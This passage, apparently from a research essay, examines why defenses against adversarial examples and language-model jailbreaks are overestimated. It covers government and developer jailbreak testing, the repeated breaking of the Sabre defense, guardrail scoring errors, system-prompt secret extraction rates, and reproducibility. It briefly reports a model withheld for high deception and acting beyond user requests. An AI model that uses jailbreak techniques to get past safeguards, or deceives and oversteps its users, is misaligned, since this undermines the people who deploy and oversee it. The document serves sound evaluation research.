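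Like Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen image defenses, these twelve were chosen to cover a range of techniques, so we can't infer from them what share of all language-model defenses would fail. The evaluators also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested only whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it took. A filter can still be useful if it stops casual attackers, a limited value that Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. But in that case, a near-zero attack success rate describes protection against known attacks, which is much less than most readers would take "robust" to mean.

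### What government testers found in deployed systems

AISI's tests of commercial systems do measure how many hours of expert work an attack takes. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many forbidden requests. By December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

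The work needed to jailbreak some systems had risen sharply. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a working jailbreak for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly forty times as long. But other recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and a model that was well defended on biology was often much easier to break on other subjects. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

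Results from 2026 don't clearly extend the upward trend. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

OpenAI's next model provides an unusually direct comparison between a developer's number and an outside result, because the developer published both. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. It scored the best one by how many tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark an attacker could complete with the model's help:

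| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, safeguards not blocking | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

The 0% applies to one attack, which OpenAI had already studied and used to improve the system. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private testing companies had also examined the safeguards, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found.

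The figures "over seven hours", "six hours" and "within hours" are not directly comparable, because the first concerns biology and the other two concern cyberattacks, and because the testers' access varied. That access can be far better than a real attacker's. On GPT-5.6, testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and learn at once how each attempt had been classified. In earlier biosecurity tests, OpenAI had also let AISI switch off individual protections to examine the others. Someone without this help would probably need longer. But a popular product faces far more attackers than any institute can employ as testers, and those attackers can keep trying for months.

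For the newest models, the developer's figures are easier to find than outside checks on them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the main version of GPT-5.6. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, doesn't test that figure, because AISI switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that both companies would keep new models from the institute, which would leave fewer outside results to compare.

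### Why the gaps can't be ranked on one scale

Language-model defenses have the largest gap in percentage points. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose by 94 points, while the largest fall in robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's tables was about 64. Part of that difference comes from the limits of the two metrics. A defense with a reported robust accuracy of 47% can lose at most 47 points, while a reported attack success rate of 2% can rise by 98. Language-model defenses tend to have near-perfect reported protection, so their results can worsen by more.

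An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts are counted. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, someone who tries 300 times has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of succeeding at least once, or about 95%. A paper could accurately report either 1% or 95% for the same defense. Robust accuracy avoids this ambiguity in principle, because it counts an image as broken if any allowed change breaks it.

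Rando and colleagues identify deeper obstacles to evaluating language-model defenses. Teams attacking an image classifier can agree on a perturbation budget of 8/255, but there is no comparable limit on what someone may type into a chatbot. Teams that permit different attacks may therefore measure different things. Image researchers also have strong automated attacks, while the best attacks on language models often come from people, so the result depends on who was hired and for how long.

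Deciding whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded takes more judgment than checking whether an image was misclassified, because someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Evaluators often use another language model for this, and it may count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is useless. The scoring model can also make a defense look better than it is. If the defense filters answers with the same model that later scores them, it will get a perfect score by definition. A defense can also reach a 0% attack success rate by refusing every request, so the rate means little without a measure of how useful the system remains.

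Another problem with commercial systems is that they change, often without notice. Anyone can rerun an attack on a saved image classifier years later and get the same labels, while a jailbreak reported to a developer may stop working within days. That is good for users, but later researchers can't repeat the test or tell whether the system has become more robust in general.

Researchers could make language-model results more comparable by placing artificial limits on attackers, such as allowing them only a short text of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favor such well-defined problems for scientific work because progress on them can be measured. They also acknowledge the opposing view that unrestricted attacks are the real security problem and that small changes to pixels were only a simplified stand-in for it.

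## Why do authors overestimate their own defenses?

Authors overestimate their defenses mostly because they test them with poorly aimed attacks, and academic publishing gives them little reason to discover the mistake. They may use too little computing power, lack skill at attacking, make errors in the evaluation, or respond to incentives to report high robustness. These causes can combine, since people look harder for errors when they have a reason to find them. But each has a different remedy, so it helps to test them separately.

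### Computing effort

Stopping an attack too early makes a defense look more robust than it is, as happened with the ensemble defense by Pang and colleagues. But too little computing can't explain most of the gap between reported and independently measured robustness. Croce and Hein used about as much computing as the designers did on average, and they lowered the reported figure for 48 of 49 models. Some designers must have used less than that average, but overall Croce and Hein's attacks succeeded more often with a similar amount of computing.

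Croce and Hein also measured how much the choice of attack matters by running several versions of PGD, with equal computation, on 43 of the models. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary version with the usual loss function, and 48.53% under a version that adjusts its own step size and uses a different loss function. Most of the difference came from the new loss function, which lowered accuracy to 50.47% when used with ordinary PGD.

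The usual measure of robustness, which relies on PGD, can fail because of rounding alone. A classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If its designer multiplies every score by 1,000, the classifier's answers stay the same, but its probability for the right answer can get so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and running it for more steps doesn't help. Croce and Hein found a published model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

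The only reported figure that AutoAttack did not lower came from Qin and colleagues, who had tested their defense unusually thoroughly. They started PGD 180 times on each image and ran 200 steps each time, or 36,000 steps per image, which took far more computation than AutoAttack. So designers who put enough computation into a sound attack can report a figure that holds up, at least against a standard test.

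### Skill at attacking

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined a set of defenses, nearly all of which the designers had already tested with an adaptive attack. They beat these defenses with existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. They call the problem "methodological rather than technical".

The designers often lacked the judgment to choose the right attack. A defense by Xiao and colleagues deliberately makes the model's output change abruptly when the image changes slightly, which destroys the gradient. One gradient-based attack in Croce and Hein's set left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Another attack in the set, which tries random changes and doesn't use gradients, cut accuracy to 20.44%, compared with the 52.4% the designers had reported.

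A designer can also test a defense with an attack that maximizes the wrong measure. The measure should reflect how close the model is to a mistake, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers had chosen a poor one. Even the image that scored highest on it might not have fooled the model, in which case more computing wouldn't have helped.

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers contributed to the problem. These papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, and left out how the researchers found it and what had failed. Designers could therefore copy the attack but not learn the reasoning behind it. Carlini adds that thinking like an attacker is hard, especially for people with a machine learning background. Croce and Hein found that even designers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could still evaluate their defenses poorly.

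### Errors in the code: the Sabre case

Some overestimates come from bugs. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a top computer security conference, accepted Diallo and Patras's defense Sabre for 2024. Sabre filters each image to remove an attacker's changes, then passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) describes breaking Sabre four times, each time by changing one line of code or one setting.

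Sabre's designers tested it with an attack that ignored its filter when calculating how to change the pixels. This helps when a filter destroys the gradient, but Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, so the attack discarded useful information. Carlini changed the line of code that made the attack ignore the filter. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy then fell below 5%, and it reached zero when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to zero.

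The designers acknowledged that the attack worked and changed the defense. The new version rounded the pixel values, a step their paper had not mentioned. They told Carlini the rounding had always been part of the defense and was too unimportant to describe. Ordinary rounding has no useful gradient, so they had written a smoothed version. Its slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so an attack that followed the gradient would move away from the adversarial examples.

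This time, Carlini made the attack ignore the rounding. It then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, although he had to train that model himself with the designers' code. On MNIST, where the new version turned every pixel fully black or fully white, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. Other researchers had reported a 13% success rate in 2017 against black-and-white rounding alone, so adding Sabre had apparently made the defense weaker.

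The designers replied that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment. Carlini asked for the details for six weeks, then published his attack in early May 2024. Later that month, the designers released a trained model and about 300 lines of changes, which again included components that the paper did not describe. One new line rounded the data to a few fixed levels with no smoothing. This made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD could not update its inputs and Sabre appeared to be 90% robust. When Carlini turned the line off to search for adversarial examples and back on to test them, accuracy fell to zero.

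In June, the designers released a fourth version without rounding and said it matched their original experiments. This contradicted what they had told Carlini more than once, that the rounding was necessary and that they had left it out of the first release by accident. When he ran their own attack on the fourth version, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 100%. An attack that raises accuracy is probably moving in the wrong direction, so he negated the step size. Accuracy then fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. He sent the designers the altered images, but they were unwilling to check them.

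This is Carlini's account, but he prints the designers' reply to his general criticisms in full. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean running several existing attacks and keeping the most effective one for each input, and they considered designing an attack against Sabre to be outside the paper's scope. Their comparison also favored Sabre. They reported about 30% accuracy for ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, where the established figure is above 90%, and explained that they had trained the comparison model against a weaker, 7-step attack.

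All four faults made Sabre look stronger than it was, as bugs in an attack nearly always do. A few bugs make a defense look weaker, for example by letting the attack change pixels more than the budget allows, but the designers will probably look for the cause of such a disappointing result.

### A result that could not be right

Readers could have rejected one of Sabre's results without running any code. Its designers reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5 (Carlini, 2024, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*).

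MNIST pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from medium gray. The attacker can therefore turn every test image into the same gray square without exceeding the budget.

The classifier now receives an identical picture for all ten digits. If it labels the gray square a 3, it is right only for the images that were originally 3s. Using the earlier notation, where c(x, y) is 1 if the model labels x correctly, and writing g for the gray square,

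robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ c(g, yᵢ).

The right-hand side is the share of test images whose correct label matches the label the model gives to g. The ten digits are about equally common, so this is about 10%. The limit applies to every model, regardless of its training, including models that guess randomly. Any higher figure means the attack failed to find the gray square.

In their reply, the designers accepted the argument in theory but said it didn't guarantee that any attack method would find such a change. That is true, but it means the 60% measures how well their attack searched and is almost no evidence of what Sabre can withstand.

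Sabre's accuracy on a set of recorded speech commands should also have raised suspicion, because it rose from 83.57% without an attack to more than 95% under PGD. The designers said this was because Sabre filters more strongly when there is more noise, and so also removes noise that was already in the recordings. Carlini points out that in that case, leaving the recordings unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the ones the designers ran.

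### Refusals credited to the wrong component

A stronger attack would have exposed Sabre's bugs, but there are evaluation errors that no attack would expose. *0%, 45%, or 99%* examines one such error in tests of guardrails, which are filters that check a request before a language model receives it. The model also refuses many harmful requests because of its own safety training. When a system with a guardrail refuses a request, either the guardrail or the model may be responsible, but papers usually report only the total refusals.

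The two are easy to separate. When the guard blocks a request, the system returns a fixed message and never runs the model. An evaluator can count those messages and credit the remaining refusals to the model. The study did this for one text guard in front of two open-weight models, with 100 harmful requests per test:

| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share |
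|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request hidden in an image | 0 | all of them | 0% |
| The disguised request the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

In the last row's test, the attacker disguised the request to hide it from the guard, but the evaluator gave the guard the plain version, which could not happen in real use. Attack success was 1%, compared with 25–48% when the guard read the disguised version. The attack, requests, guard and models were the same in both tests, so finding the mistake requires checking which text the guard read, not making the attack stronger.

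Careful evaluators can make this mistake too. The reference code that the team worked from stores only one version of each prompt, so it can't distinguish the plain request from the disguised one, and anyone who reuses the code unchanged repeats the error. The team also examined a widely used benchmark and four other sets of test code. Some of them made the mistake easy to make, but the team found no other published figure inflated by it. In the one known case, another defense's largest measured benefit shrank from 63 percentage points to 3 when the team gave it the disguised text instead.

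A system can be safe even if its guard contributes nothing, because the model may refuse the requests anyway. But a company that buys the guard and puts it in front of a more compliant model will get much less protection than it expects.

### What reviewers reward

Carlini doesn't believe that designers set out to test their defenses badly. But developing a strong attack takes time, and nobody requires it. Someone who has spent six months on a defense also has little to gain from breaking it, because conferences don't accept papers about defenses that fail.

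Reviewers also favor bold claims. In Carlini's experience, a defense gets into a conference only if its designers say it works under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Reviewers turn down good papers with narrower claims, even though these are more likely to be true.

A preference for publishing defenses that appear to work can fill the published record with errors even if every designer is honest. Suppose 100 teams invent defenses that add no robustness. Ninety run a working attack, see the defense fail and drop the idea. The other ten have a bug like Sabre's, measure high robustness and publish. All ten published numbers are wrong, even though only 10% of the teams made a mistake.

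Peer review should catch such errors but often doesn't. S&P's reviewers accepted Sabre despite the impossible figure. A year earlier, they had accepted a defense whose designers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when each pixel could change by 2.5. Pixel values only go up to 1, so a change of 1 is enough to turn any picture into any other. Carlini thinks the reviewers, who are unpaid volunteers, either lacked the expertise or were too overworked to use it. In theoretical computer science, he says, even a reviewer from another field would know to consult an expert about a supposed solution to a famous problem. Reviewers don't seem to realize that robustness claims need the same suspicion.

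Designers also run little risk that someone will quickly and publicly break their defense, because researchers get little credit for doing so. Tramèr and colleagues published a NeurIPS paper that broke thirteen defenses, but breaking just one brings less credit. Carlini calls his first attack on Sabre "entirely uninteresting", and several people he respects tried to talk him out of publishing his criticism. He believes that hundreds of researchers, perhaps thousands, could do this work, and is surprised that so few try.

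### Evidence from drug trials

Medical studies are more likely to favor a product when its manufacturer pays for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored studies would have found the same.

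Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were in fact more likely to have satisfactory blinding, which keeps the people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also reported results that favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

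However, companies may simply test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different sponsors. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker alone had funded, but in only one of three other trials.

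Most of this effect came from publication bias. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them.

The 49% shouldn't be applied to robustness figures as a discount. Chance can push a drug trial's result in either direction, so a consistent tilt toward the sponsor is evidence of bias, but errors in a robustness test nearly always raise the score. Even designers with no stake in the result would have seen nearly all their figures fall under independent evaluation if their own attacks were mediocre, so the direction of the gap is weak evidence about their motives. To measure the effect of having a stake, researchers would have to give designers and outsiders the same defenses, time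 and computing power, which Croce and Hein's comparison did not do.

The analogy with drug trials works best for selective publication, since a defense that its designers broke and abandoned is much like a trial that the manufacturer never published. It fits Sabre less well, because selective publication can mislead even when each published trial reports its own data correctly, and Sabre's figure was wrong. A defense designer also has more freedom than the sponsor of a blinded trial, because the designer decides how hard to search for attacks and when to stop.

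### Developers who report bad news

Developers can be candid about the results of their own tests. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, and the company had planned to launch the model in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

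Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports a similar case from August. After internal evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Both cases concern what a model does or can do, not how well a defense resists attack. OpenAI also confirmed the September decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, and outsiders can't tell how many other worrying results the company hasn't disclosed. Still, OpenAI acted on bad results from its own tests, even though doing so clearly hurt the company. Its incentives differ from an academic designer's, because a company that releases a deceptive model has to deal with its customers afterward, while a researcher still has the published paper if the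 defense later fails.

### Another evaluator or a better method?

If designers overestimated their defenses only because they attacked them with too little compute, a conference could require a minimum amount, and designers could test their own defenses without an outside evaluator.

If the designers lack skill at attacks, someone else needs to test the defense, but a colleague who is good at attacks and had no part in the design might be enough. Catching coding errors also takes a second person, who must be free to change the test and not merely rerun it. The guardrail error could mislead even an evaluator with no connection to the designers. Independence doesn't help much if the evaluator depends on the designers' code. Simple checks such as the gray square work no matter who performs them.

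Rewards are the strongest reason to have someone whose interests differ from the designers' test a defense. Better rules can weaken the effect of rewards, as advance registration apparently did for drug trials, and conferences could accept more papers with modest claims. But rules can't easily specify how hard designers should think about the next attack. Sabre's designers released three repaired versions and could have looked for another weakness before each release. Carlini broke all three, including one on the day he received it.

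## Can outsiders obtain the model and code they need?

Outsiders can often get the code for a defense, but much of it no longer runs, and few releases include the trained model. Carlini could keep breaking the Sabre defense only because its designers kept releasing new versions. An evaluator who lacks working code or the trained model may have to test an imperfect copy of the defense or give up.

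### How much of the code runs

The best count for defenses comes from a project with a different aim. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected published defenses against adversarial examples to see whether AI agents could break them (the best agent they tried succeeded on 21%). They began with nearly every paper posted to the preprint server arXiv in ten years and narrowed the list in stages:

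| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers collected | 612,495 |
| Possibly about adversarial examples | about 10,000 |
| Possibly about a defense | 1,652 |
| Distinct defenses with public code | 211 |
| Code that the team could run | 46 |

Carlini and colleagues got the code running for about 22% of the 211 papers, and gave up on the rest after a few hours' work. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or from missing instructions for installing the software or training the model. The team stresses that a failure doesn't mean the paper is wrong, because often they couldn't recreate the software environment.

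Dividing 211 by 1,652 gives 13%, which is not the share of defenses with public code. The 1,652 include papers that don't propose a defense, because the team picked them out with a language model instructed to err on the side of inclusion. The team also dropped defenses that were too similar to one another. For example, it kept only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. A variant with working code could have been dropped at this stage.

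Tramèr and colleagues had much more success, obtaining code for all thirteen defenses they evaluated, either publicly or on request. But they were looking at recent papers from leading conferences, and they could spend far longer on each one. Getting code on request also depends on the designers replying, and several of the designers Croce and Hein emailed never replied.

Releases in computer security have similar problems. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published at the four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. Of these, 298 (40%) came with code. The team allowed an hour to get each program working, and 56% of the programs never ran. Another program only printed "DONE!", although its paper claimed that the system improved performance. The programs that ran and gave results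 close to those in the paper made up 20% of those released, or about 8% of all the papers.

Only 17% of the releases included a trained model. Many of these papers use machine learning for purposes other than defending models, such as detecting malware, so the rate for defenses may differ.

Availability has improved since then. In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that at four other security conferences, the share of papers with code rose from 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023, and the share with code that ran rose from under 1% to 21%. They also found 56 dead links, more than half of them to code from the previous four years.

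Some conferences now require authors to release their code and data. USENIX Security began requiring this by default in 2025, according to its *Artifact Evaluation*. For 2026, it made acceptance conditional on sharing, unless authors could convince reviewers that sharing was impossible. The files must be in a permanent archive, which rules out GitHub. Checks that the code works are still optional. NeurIPS is less strict. Its checklist for authors, reproduced in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), doesn't require code and accepts detailed instructions, a checkpoint or access to a hosted model instead.

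Many conferences also have volunteer committees that try out the code and award badges. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the usual badges are for code that can produce results, and the volunteers don't check that it produced the numbers in the paper. A higher badge is for results the committee has reproduced, but Olszewski and colleagues couldn't run about a quarter of the releases that had it. Even a deserved badge is little evidence of robustness, because the committee only reruns the authors' own attack.

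In the largest recent attempt at reproduction, volunteers used AI coding agents in July and August 2026 to check papers accepted at ICML (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). They examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or about 12%, according to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and missing code or data left many other cases unresolved. The 12% is only a rough figure because an automated judge decided the outcomes and some of the supposed refutations turned out to be wrong.

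### What each kind of release permits

In the earlier example, a defense's authors report 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 images. How thoroughly an outsider can check that result depends on what the authors have released.

With only the paper, an outsider can check whether the reported number is possible, as in the gray-square check of Sabre. To check anything more, the outsider has to build the defense from its description, which is often incomplete. Sabre's paper left out a whole step of the defense. In the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found that 267 of the 744 papers didn't describe their hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

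Code without weights is much better, because the outsider can read how the defense really works. Tramèr and colleagues got some of their attack ideas this way. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) cites an earlier test in which researchers reproduced six of seven AI papers that shared both code and data, but only five of 15 that shared just data. The difference is large, though the samples are small. The outsider still has to train the model, which can be expensive and can go wrong.

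With a checkpoint and the code to run it, an outsider can attack the exact model that the authors tested. Public collections such as RobustBench's make this easy for some defenses. If an altered image within the budget fools the model, the authors can't blame a faulty copy. The weights alone may not be enough, because many defenses have a filter or a random step outside the network.

Outsiders don't need the authors' attack code to break a defense, but it helps explain why two evaluations disagree. Tramèr and colleagues used this code to trace the difference in results for Pang's ensemble to an attack that stopped too early.

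Authors rarely publish results for each image, but outsiders need these to work out a model's robust accuracy against both sides' attacks combined. In the example, the authors' attack broke 400 images, the outsider's broke 650, and together they broke 680, for a robust accuracy of 32%. If the authors had published only their total, the outsider would know that both counts include the 100 images the model gets wrong without an attack. But the authors' other 300 images might all be among the outsider's other 550, or none of them might be, so the combined robust accuracy could be anything from 5% to 35%. If the authors also publish the altered images, anyone can check that the changes stay within the budget.

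Some defenses are available only as a closed service, so outsiders can only send inputs and read outputs. A successful attack still refutes a claim of robustness, since an attacker who knew more about the system could do the same. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the claim. All thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues evaluated were claimed to withstand an attacker who has the model's weights, and evaluators can't test such a claim properly through queries alone. They need the company to give them deeper access.

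### When the outsider has to train a copy

A low score on a retrained copy may mean that the outsider has a better attack or that the copy is worse than the original. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack on a defense in their collection doesn't prove that the original is broken, because they may have simplified the defense or chosen poor settings for it.

There is a way to separate the two explanations. Suppose the authors report 60%, and the outsider's attack reduces a retrained copy to 35%. The outsider should also run the authors' attack on the copy. If A is the copy's robust accuracy under that attack, in percent, then

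60 − 35 = (60 − A) + (A − 35).

The first bracket is the difference due to the copy, and the second is the difference due to the new attack. If A is 58, the copy accounts for only 2 points and the new attack for 23. If A is 40, the copy had already lost 20 points under the authors' own attack, so the result is little evidence about the original model. The test is imperfect because two models can score the same under a weak attack and differ under a strong one. It also requires the authors' attack code.

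Limited computing power makes bad copies more likely. Some of the releases in the 2023 study needed months of training, and Olszewski and colleagues stopped after ten hours. That limit is reasonable when checking hundreds of papers, but it would be unfair to blame the designers for how a model trained for only ten hours performs under attack.

Disputes over copies of a defense can last for weeks, as they did with Sabre. For the defenses that Croce and Hein retrained, readers can't tell how much of the drop in measured robustness came from the retraining.

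Designers shouldn't dismiss such results entirely, though, because anyone who wants to use the defense on a new problem will also have to train it from the same code. If competent outsiders follow the instructions and get much less robustness, most users probably will too. In that case, the method is less useful than it appeared, even if the original measurement was sound.

### Systems that keep changing

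Of 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, 53 (74%) gave too little detail to identify the model tested, according to *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). None of the papers discussed the problem. A name like "GPT-4" isn't enough, because it covers several dated versions (snapshots) and companies can update a model without changing its name.

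Evertz's team gave models a secret key, instructed them not to reveal it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on another. The difference is far too large to be chance. A paper that identified the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" might have reported either number.

Even when a model's weights are public, its measured robustness can depend on which copy is tested. People often run quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. For 4-bit copies of Meta's CodeLlama, the attack success rate was 15.49% with the version packaged by Ollama and 58.16% with the one from TheBloke, another distributor. The two distributors' uncompressed versions had similar rates, 18.21% and 19.39%.

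Outsiders can keep a copy of public weights, but once a company withdraws a snapshot of a closed model, they can no longer repeat a test or try a new attack on it. The company can also change a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 after AISI's tests. A robustness number for a closed service therefore applies to one version on one date. If the company says it has since fixed the problem, outsiders cannot check this until they can test again.

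### Who scores the answers

For language models, even an outsider with the right model and the right attack can get a different number by using a different judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways. One of the methods translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its results over the 150 combinations of request and model were:

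| How the answers were scored | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 language model with written criteria | 4 | 2.7% |

The phrase search counts any answer without a stock refusal as a success. When the team read the 50 answers selected for one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The Qwen3 judge is not the strictest on every jailbreak. On another one, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, it counted 37.3% of answers as successes, while the classifier counted none. The study does not have human labels for each answer, so each judge's error rate is unknown.

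The judges didn't always score the same answer, because some attacks produce several answers to a request and each scoring method had its own way of choosing among them. Nguyen and colleagues note that a fair comparison requires the judges to score the same saved responses.

To reproduce a judge's scores, outsiders need to know its model, instructions and scoring formula as well as its name. The Qwen3 judge used the instructions from StrongREJECT, a published benchmark, but with a different model, so the accuracy checks on the original judge don't apply to it. The Qwen3 judge rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. The formula converts both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. An earlier thesis on the same experiments left the conversion out of its equation. Anyone who used that equation with the 0.5 threshold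 would have counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, because the lowest possible average would be 1.

Larger samples don't remove the disagreement. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) ran two common judges on more than five million answers. The judges' success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models, so changing the judge can change which defense looks better. The paper also varied small details of one attack on one model. Among reasonable setups with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system prompt, it was 47%.

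A judge that runs on a closed service can change too. Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment that used "GPT-4" to detect hateful posts. One snapshot caught 82% of them, and a later one caught 41%. Judging jailbreaks is a similar task, so an evaluator who reruns an old test with the current version of the judge may get a different attack success rate even if the defense is the same.

### A minimum release

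Some of what a robustness paper should release is ordinary good practice. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) asks for the exact version of each software library, the exact division of the data, and the random seeds, with the code that reproduces the paper's figures kept separate from any general-purpose library. A third party who wants to check a robustness number also needs some things that are particular to attacks. For an image classifier, a sufficient release would contain:

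- the threat model, including the budget, and a list of the test images;
- the checkpoint, with code for the complete defense, including every filter, rounding step and random choice;
- the checkpoint of the same model without the defense, for comparison;
- the authors' attack code with all its settings, and a single command that reproduces the published number;
- the result for each image under each attack, with the altered images;
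- the training code and hyperparameters, so that others can see whether the method works a second time.

All of this should be in a permanent archive, and someone outside the team should have tried to run it on a clean machine.

A language-model defense needs a few more items:

- the snapshot's identifier and the test date or, for public weights, the exact file and its quantization;
- the system prompt and the template that formats each message;
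- every attack prompt and every response, with the number of attempts allowed per request;
- the judge's exact version, instructions, scoring formula and threshold;
- human labels for a sample of the responses. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand.

Some of the responses may be dangerous to publish. USENIX already lets authors put sensitive files in an archive with restricted access, as long as they share everything else.

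With these files, an outsider could run the command and confirm the 60% in the example, check that the altered images stay within the budget, and look for steps the paper doesn't mention. They could then try new attacks on the same model. A company that won't release its weights could still give outside evaluators access to the tested snapshot, with its filters, for a fixed period after publishing a robustness figure.

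## Can a standard test or an AI agent do the independent evaluation?

A standard test takes little effort and can expose many badly overestimated defenses, but it can't confirm that a defense is robust. AI agents could do more, because they can read a defense's code and design an attack for it. In tests from 2025, though, they failed against most real defenses.

### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack, the test that Croce and Hein ran on dozens of published models, combines four attacks.

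Two of them are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, since users often set it wrong. They begin with steps twice as large as the perturbation budget and check their progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the model's error, or if the best result has stalled, they halve the step size and return to the most damaging image found so far. This makes the search wide at the start and finer toward the end.

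The two versions measure the model's error differently. One uses cross-entropy, the usual measure, which can fail through rounding when a model's scores are very large. The other uses a ratio. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the model's three highest category scores for an image it still labels correctly, the ratio is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

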